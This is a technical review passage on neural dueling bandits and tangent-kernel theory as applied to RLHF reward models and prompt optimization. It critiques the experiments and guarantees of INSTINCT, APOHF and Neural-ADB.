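*Deep Learning Through A Telescoping Lens* (2024) explains why averaging the weights of two training runs sometimes works. Once the gradients stop changing, the averaged network is nearly identical to an ensemble that averages the two networks' predictions. Fort and colleagues saw a related transition in networks trained from scratch. They copied a partly trained network and trained the two copies separately. If they made the copies within the first two or three epochs, networks on the straight line between the two final sets of weights had much higher error.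 If they made the copies later, this increase in error disappeared.

However, successful weight averaging does not show that fine-tuning was linear. *Rewarded soups* (2023) interpolates between models fine-tuned on different rewards from a shared pretrained start. Its working hypothesis is that the interpolated model earns at least the interpolated rewards, which can be true of a nonlinear network. The paper also interpolates the models that act or write answers, not reward models. Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues found that adding weight changes worked for CLIP even though its fine-tuning was not linear.

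For reward models, testing the equation above would be more informative than comparing accuracies. Researchers could fine-tune two reward models from the same starting point, average their weights, and measure the difference between the two sides of the equation in units of reward. A large difference would rule out the linear regime, but a small one would show only that the network is nearly linear between the two sets of fine-tuned weights, which may both be far from the starting point.

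### From classifiers to reward models

Fort, Malladi, Ortiz-Jimenez, Rahimi Afzal and their colleagues all made their measurements on classifiers. None of the four studies measured the tangent kernel of a reward model trained on comparisons, so applying their results to RLHF is an extrapolation.

Small changes in the tangent kernel can matter a great deal for duels, because duels depend on differences between gradients. Suppose two answers to the same question each have a kernel value of 1 with themselves and 0.95 with each other, as might happen when they share a long prompt. The squared length of their contrast, the difference between their gradients, is $1+1-2\times0.95=0.1$. If fine-tuning raises each answer's kernel value with itself by 0.02 and lowers their value with each other by 0.02, no entry of the kernel changes by much more than 2%, but the squared length of the contrast rises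 by 80%, to 0.18. A kernel distance computed on single answers could therefore be small while the confidence widths for duels are badly wrong. The relevant matrix contains the inner products of contrasts.

For a large reward model, post-hoc linearization is easier than a full kernel comparison because it needs only the derivative of the output for each answer in the direction $\theta_t-\theta_0$, which standard software computes without storing the whole gradient. The useful result would be the typical error in reward differences, because two reward models can rank most pairs the same way and still differ in the size of the reward gaps.

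### What a theorem for a pretrained start would need

In the bandit proofs, random starting weights make a wide network's kernel predictable from its architecture and ensure that few ReLU units are close to switching on or off. Arranging the weights symmetrically makes the network's initial output zero while keeping useful gradients in every layer. Pretrained weights don't guarantee any of these properties, their kernel depends on the pretraining data, and its effective dimension has to be measured.

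The ellipsoid and log-determinant arguments carry over more easily, because they work for any feature map that stays fixed. Pretrained gradients qualify if the starting weights do not depend on the comparisons. This rules out first fitting the head to the same comparisons, as Malladi and colleagues did with their classification data, unless the head uses a separate part of the data. A learner can obtain zero output by subtracting the pretrained model's own reward,

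$$r(x;\theta)=h(x;\theta)-h(x;\theta_0),$$

which leaves all gradients unchanged. The head must start away from zero, or the inner layers would again have no gradients.

The proof would also need a different assumption about the reward. Published proofs require an invertible kernel matrix, but Rahimi Afzal and colleagues found smallest eigenvalues close to zero in almost every LoRA kernel they computed, even though each used only 32 examples. Small eigenvalues keep the effective dimension low but can make the reward's norm very large, so a theorem would have to assume that the true reward is close to a function of moderate norm under the pretrained kernel.

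That leaves the error of the linear model. Let $\epsilon$ be a limit on the total error in any reward difference, from both the linear approximation of the network and the part of the true reward that the pretrained gradients cannot represent. The following estimate is derived here from the proof for NDB-UCB and is not a published result. It ignores changes in the gradients themselves. Each past duel contributes an error of at most $\epsilon/4$ to the zero-gradient condition, because the sigmoid's slope never exceeds $1/4$. Over $t$ duels, this adds at most $\epsilon\sqrt t/(4\kappa)$ to the confidence multiplier. Inserting that into the regret bound adds about

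$$0.53\,\frac{\epsilon}{\kappa}\sqrt{c_0\,\tilde d_{\text{pair}}}\;T .$$

With $\kappa=0.105$, $\tilde d_{\text{pair}}=50$ and $c_0=1$, the bound allows an extra loss of 0.36 per round if the reward differences are off by $\epsilon=0.01$. For the bound to stay of order $\sqrt T$, $\epsilon$ would have to fall roughly as $1/\sqrt T$. In the published proofs, widening the network makes $\epsilon$ fall this fast, but a pretrained model has a fixed width.

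Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues fine-tuned CLIP in its tangent space. Training the reward model the same way would make the reward linear in the trained parameters at any width, so the gradients would stay fixed and the network's part of $\epsilon$ would be zero. The remaining error is the part of people's preferences that the pretrained gradients cannot express, and more comparisons would not reduce it.

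## Prompt optimization and response selection with language models

A language model's accuracy on a task depends heavily on the wording of the instruction. Neural bandits suit searching for a good wording because each trial costs money or takes a person's time. The same methods can pick the best of several answers or decide which comparisons to send to annotators. In every comparison-based experiment below, the preferences came from a formula or another model, not from people.

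### Searching for instructions with numerical scores

*Use Your INSTINCT* (Lin, Wu and colleagues, 2023) applies NeuralUCB to the search for ChatGPT instructions. The user supplies examples of a task, such as words paired with their opposites, and the method searches for an instruction that makes ChatGPT produce the right outputs. A smaller open model, Vicuna-13B, writes the instructions from five examples and a soft prompt, which is a set of numbers placed in front of the text's embeddings. Changing the soft prompt can change the instruction Vicuna writes.

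Before the search, INSTINCT generates 10,000 soft prompts and stores Vicuna's final-layer representation of each, a vector of 5,120 numbers. Each round then has three steps:

1. A network with one hidden layer of 100 units learns to predict scores from the stored vectors.
2. The algorithm draws 1,000 of the soft prompts at random and picks the one with the highest predicted score plus bonus.
3. Vicuna turns that soft prompt into an instruction, and ChatGPT's accuracy with it on a validation set becomes the new score.

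A run scores 40 random instructions and then 125 chosen ones. For most tasks, Lin and colleagues also tried nine settings of the soft prompts. If each setting got a full run, the first trial on one of those tasks scored about 1,500 instructions.

They tested the method on 30 small language tasks. The table covers the 20 tasks where at least one method scored below 80%. Its last column averages the published test scores.

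| Method | Tasks with the best score | Average rank | Mean score |
|---|---|---|---|
| APE (resamples good instructions) | 3 | 3.8 | 46.6% |
| InstructZero (Bayesian optimization) | 3 | 3.2 | 53.6% |
| PromptBreeder (evolutionary) | 4 | 2.65 | 57.1% |
| EvoPrompt (evolutionary) | 8 | 2.25 | 57.2% |
| INSTINCT | 11 | 2.1 | 59.1% |

INSTINCT leads EvoPrompt by less than two points on average, but results vary widely between tasks. On the task of giving a word's second letter, INSTINCT scored 10% and APE scored 75%. Having ChatGPT rephrase each of Vicuna's instructions before evaluating it raised INSTINCT's score to 97%. The bandit had been searching a poor set of candidate instructions, and an exploration bonus only changes which candidates it tries, not how good they are.

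Of these methods, InstructZero is the closest to a plain kernel method because it uses a Gaussian process. But its kernel compares the raw soft prompts, while INSTINCT uses Vicuna's representation of them. Soft prompts that produce the same instruction lie close together in that representation, so INSTINCT can avoid testing the same instruction twice. A Gaussian process on the same representation would have shown whether INSTINCT's neural network itself helps.

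### Removing the bonus from INSTINCT

The theory gives the form of INSTINCT's bonus but not its size, and Lin and colleagues set the multiplier to 1. They compute the bonus from the trained network's gradients at its current weights. They keep only the diagonal of the gradient matrix because the full matrix would have about 260 billion entries.

They also ran 16 tasks with the multiplier set to zero, which removes the bonus. The bonus raised the score on 11 tasks, lowered it on four and made no difference on one. The mean score was 59.3% with the bonus and 56.0% without it. Nearly half of that difference comes from one task, unscrambling words, where accuracy was 65% with the bonus and 41% without. The median gain was 1.5 points.

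The evidence is too weak to call the improvement dramatic, as Lin and colleagues do. They give no standard errors for this test. In the main experiment, the standard error for counting objects was 7 points, more than twice the 3-point gain from the bonus on that task. The version without a bonus still explores, because it starts with 40 random instructions and considers a random tenth of the candidates in each round. The test suggests that some extra exploration helps, but it can't show that gradients are the right way to direct it.

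### Searching with comparisons

INSTINCT needs a validation set with known answers, which someone chatting with a language model rarely has. *Prompt Optimization with Human Feedback* (Lin, Dai and colleagues, 2024) replaced the scores with comparisons. Its algorithm, APOHF, picks two prompts, shows the user the response to each, and records which response the user prefers. APOHF appeared after another method, ZOPO, had improved on INSTINCT's results.

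APOHF uses the same leader-and-challenger rule as NDB-UCB. Its network has two hidden layers of 32 units and takes a fixed embedding as input. In each of 150 rounds, the learner resets the network and trains it on all past comparisons for 1,000 epochs. At the end it recommends the prompt with the highest predicted score among those it has tried.

| Task | Candidates | Network input | Source of the simulated preferences |
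|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions for 30 language tasks | 200 instructions written by ChatGPT | Text embedding of the instruction | Accuracy on 20 validation examples |
| Descriptions for the image generator DALL-E 3 | 200 rewordings for each of four scenes | Embedding of the generated image | Similarity to a target image |
| Answers to 10 user questions | 50 ChatGPT answers per question | Text embedding of question and answer | Score from a fine-tuned GPT-2 model |

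APOHF outperformed all three baselines on the three kinds of task, though Lin and colleagues present most of these results only as curves. They also list some of the instructions it found, with their accuracies. For picking the larger of two animals, the recommended instruction's accuracy rose from 30% at the start to 55% after 60 comparisons and 100% after 120. For classifying sentiment, accuracy was still zero after 60 comparisons and 90% after 120. For finding the second letter of a word, accuracy reached 100% within four comparisons. These accuracies were measured on the validation examples that generated the preferences, so they are not comparable with INSTINCT's test scores.

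In the image experiment, the method reduces the number of comparisons but not the number of images generated. The network takes the embedding of each generated image as input, so the learner needs an image for every candidate before it can choose the first pair. With 200 candidates, it generates 200 images for at most 150 comparisons.

### An unusually consistent judge

Lin and colleagues rescaled the scores to have mean 0 and variance 100 so that the simulated choices would not be too noisy. This makes the simulated user far more consistent than most people. If the scores are normally distributed, half of all random pairs differ by more than 9.5, and the better instruction wins such a duel more than 99.99% of the time. On the original accuracy scale, where two scores differ by at most 1, the better instruction would win at most 73% of its duels.

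The rescaling makes learning easier, but it also makes the theory useless. The best and worst of 200 normally distributed scores would differ by about 55, which would make the link-curvature constant $\kappa$ about $10^{-24}$. The multiplier $\nu_T$ prescribed for NDB-UCB would then be at least 2 trillion, whereas Lin and colleagues used 1 for text and 10 for images.

In further tests with noisier preferences, APOHF's lead shrank as the noise increased, and at the highest noise level all the methods performed about equally. The main results therefore probably overstate the advantage a real user would see.

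### Baselines and missing comparisons

Two of the baselines are weak. Random search recommends a random prompt each round and ignores the feedback, so its recommendations don't improve on average. The linear dueling bandit cannot represent nonlinear preferences over the embeddings.

The third baseline, DoubleTS, explores with an ensemble of networks, a comparison missing from the earlier simulations. It trains ten small networks and runs Thompson sampling twice to choose a pair. APOHF beat it while training only one network. However, DoubleTS used Thompson sampling for its final recommendation too, while APOHF recommended the option with the highest prediction. Random draws help with exploration but make a final recommendation worse. The comparison would have been fairer if DoubleTS had based its recommendation on the average of the ten networks' predictions.

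Lin and colleagues ran their ablations on response selection. Performance fell when they replaced APOHF's pairs with random ones. This change removes both the leader and the bonus, so performance may have fallen because the method no longer tested the answers that looked best.

Setting the bonus to zero also reduced performance. But without a bonus, the leader-and-challenger rule produces only self-duels. If the code follows APOHF's published formula, which allows self-duels, the ablation tests a learner that receives no information. Raising the bonus multiplier from 1 to 10 made little difference, so the exact size of the bonus, which a confidence theorem would determine, seems to matter little on this task.

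The theoretical justification in the paper's appendix uses a score that is linear in the embedding instead of a neural network. Assuming that the confidence bound holds, Lin and colleagues show that the two options' combined shortfall is at most three times the bonus. They describe this as intuition rather than a complete analysis. The theory supplies APOHF's selection rule and the form of its bonus, but no guarantee for its network.

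### Choosing answers and routing questions

The experiment on choosing answers is closest to RLHF because the learner has to generalize across questions. The learner cycles through the ten questions, so after 20 rounds it has made two comparisons per question, covering at most four of that question's 50 answers.

For a question about what to do in Atlantic City, the selected answer's score rose from 82 to 180 over those 20 rounds. The first answer was a single paragraph, and the final one was a long numbered list. The network may have learned from other questions that the GPT-2 judge gives detailed lists higher scores. If so, it is quickly learning general features of how the judge scores answers, and it would learn the judge's biases just as quickly.

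A dueling bandit could also route each question to one of several language models, with the models as the options and the question as the context. Here a neural reward model has a clear advantage over the simplest linear one. Suppose the features are a vector $q$ for the question placed next to a vector $m$ for the model. A linear reward has the form $\theta_q^\top q+\theta_m^\top m$, so the difference between two models is

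$$\theta_m^\top(m_1-m_2).$$

When a linear learner compares two models' scores on the same question, the question's contribution cancels, so the same model wins on every question. To choose different models for different questions, the learner would need features that combine the question and model vectors, such as products of their coordinates. A neural network can learn such combinations, so it can learn that one model is better at code and another at translation. This difference in what the two methods can represent is not evidence that gradient bonuses make a router better.

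### Choosing which comparisons to buy

A developer who pays annotators cares about the final reward model or policy, not about the quality of the answers shown along the way. Neural-ADB, by Verma, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Active Human Feedback Collection via Neural Contextual Dueling Bandits*, therefore chooses the question as well as the two answers. Its aim is a small worst suboptimality gap,

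$$\Delta_T=\max_c\Big[\max_a f(c,a)-f(c,\pi_T(c))\Big],$$

where $\pi_T(c)$ is the answer that the final policy chooses for question $c$. A policy that is excellent on 999 questions and terrible on one has a large gap. Choosing questions uniformly at random can leave the gap at a constant size, according to an earlier result by Das and colleagues that the paper cites.

In each round, Neural-ADB does the following:

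1. For every question, it finds the pair of answers whose reward difference has the largest gradient width, and it picks the question with the largest of these widths.
2. It takes the answer to that question with the highest predicted reward as the leader.
3. It chooses a challenger from the other answers by optimism or Thompson sampling, as in NDB-UCB and NDB-TS.
4. It asks for a preference and retrains the network.

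Excluding the leader from the challengers prevents self-duels. The final policy gives each question the answer with the highest predicted reward.

### Problems with the Neural-ADB guarantee

Verma and colleagues claim that the gap falls as $\sqrt{\tilde d/T}$ up to logarithmic factors, where $\tilde d$ is the pairwise effective dimension. They present this as an improvement by a factor of about $\sqrt{\tilde d}$ over earlier algorithms, but the improvement depends on an error in the proof.

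The proof needs every contrast to have a small width after $T$ comparisons. It assumes that the average of $zz^\top$ in each round is at most some matrix $\Sigma_{\max}$, then uses the smallest eigenvalue of $\Sigma_{\max}$ to argue that the data cover every direction. But an upper bound on this average can't guarantee coverage. If there are two perpendicular directions and all 1,000 comparisons lie along the first, the assumption holds with $\Sigma_{\max}=I$. For a regularization of 1 and 95% probability, the theorem bounds the width by 0.035 in both directions, but the width in the second is still 1.

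Replacing the upper limit with a lower limit would repair the logic but conflict with the condition on network width. If each contrast $z$ has length at most $L$, the smallest eigenvalue of the average of $zz^\top$ is at most $L^2/p$ for a network with $p$ weights. The bound on the confidence width after $T$ comparisons is then no better than $\sqrt{p/T}$. The tangent-kernel part of the proof requires $p$ to be much larger than $T$, so this bound is larger than the confidence width before any data is collected.

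A simpler argument avoids the problem if the learner shows the annotator the most uncertain pair itself. This derivation is not in the paper. Widths never grow as data accumulate, so the largest width at the end, $w_{\max}$, is no larger than the width of the pair shown in any earlier round. The log-determinant argument from NDB-UCB then gives

$$T\,w_{\max}^2\le\sum_{t=1}^T w_t^2\le2c_0\,\tilde d,\qquad\text{so}\qquad \Delta_T\le\alpha_T\sqrt{\frac{2c_0\,\tilde d}{T}}+2\epsilon,$$

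where $\epsilon$ is the network's approximation error. Since the multiplier $\alpha_T$ contains $\sqrt{\tilde d}/\kappa$, the rate is $\tilde d/(\kappa\sqrt T)$ when the reward's norm is small. The claimed improvement by $\sqrt{\tilde d}$ disappears.

Neural-ADB does not meet this argument's condition, because it picks the question with the most uncertain pair of answers and then usually shows a different pair. Suppose a question has two good answers and two bad ones. Once the algorithm is confident enough to rule out the bad answers, it compares only the good ones, so its uncertainty about which bad answer is worse levels off above zero. If that uncertainty is the largest across all questions, the algorithm keeps returning to this question and learns nothing more about the others.

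### Neural-ADB in simulation

Verma and colleagues tested Neural-ADB with artificial rewards, using the squared and cosine functions from the NDB experiments and a sine function. They used 10 options with 20 coordinates each, a network with two hidden layers of 50 units, and a bonus multiplier of 1. The baselines included random choice, three earlier active-learning methods, and neural versions of two of those methods.

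The optimistic version of Neural-ADB had the lowest mean gap and the lowest average regret on all three reward functions. It also had the lowest worst-case gap on the squared and sine rewards, but not on the cosine reward. These results appear only as curves. The neural baselines use the same type of reward model as Neural-ADB but select comparisons differently, so the results suggest that concentrating on promising answers helps on typical questions. The guarantee, however, concerns the worst-case gap. None of the listed baselines keeps Neural-ADB's leader and chooses the challenger at random, which would isolate the effect of the gradient bonus.

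*Active Human Feedback Collection via Neural Contextual Dueling Bandits* reports results "on preference datasets" in its conference abstract, but the workshop version more accurately calls them "synthetic preference datasets". Verma and colleagues list applying the method to language model alignment as future work.

### The claim about reward models in RLHF

*Neural Dueling Bandits*, by Verma and colleagues, presents Theorem 1 as a guarantee on the quality of the reward model in RLHF and explains the connection in Appendix E. NDB and RLHF use the same loss function. The theorem also allows the choice of each pair to depend on earlier outcomes, so it could cover actively collected data, but its other conditions are much harder to meet.

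| Condition of Theorem 1 | A typical large reward model |
|---|---|
| One reward function generates all the preferences | Doubtful, because annotators disagree with one another |
| Rewards lie between −1 and 1, so no answer wins more than 88% of its duels | Fails if some answers are nonsense |
| The kernel matrix has a positive smallest eigenvalue | Possible for distinct answers, but near-duplicates push it towards zero |
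| The network is fully connected, with ReLU units and input vectors of length 1 | Fails, because the model is a transformer that takes tokens as input |
| The width is of order $T^{10}$, after correcting the proof | Fails, since 100,000 comparisons would need about $10^{50}$ units per layer |
| Training starts from random weights with zero output | Fails, because developers start from pretrained weights |
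| Training reaches an exact minimum of a loss with a penalty anchored at the starting weights | Fails in ordinary training, which stops early and rarely uses that penalty |
| The options come from the rounds that the proof covers | Fails once the language model writes new answers during reinforcement learning |

Some of these failures may be harmless, since the measurements on fine-tuned classifiers suggest that a transformer sometimes stays close to its linear approximation.

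The last row describes a more basic problem. Theorem 1 covers only options that were available during the learner's rounds, but reinforcement learning moves the language model towards new answers with high predicted rewards. A guarantee for these new answers would need a bound on the reward function's norm over all possible answers, and enough comparisons between answers that differ in similar ways.

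Even if every condition held, the bound would require many comparisons to guarantee useful accuracy. With $\kappa=0.105$, $\lambda=1$, a pairwise effective dimension of 50 and 95% probability, the multiplier $\alpha_T$ is about 72, excluding the terms for the reward's norm and the network's error. For a contrast of length 1, the guaranteed error falls below 2, the largest possible difference between rewards, only after about 1,300 comparisons along that direction. Guaranteeing an error below 0.2 would take about 130,000 comparisons.
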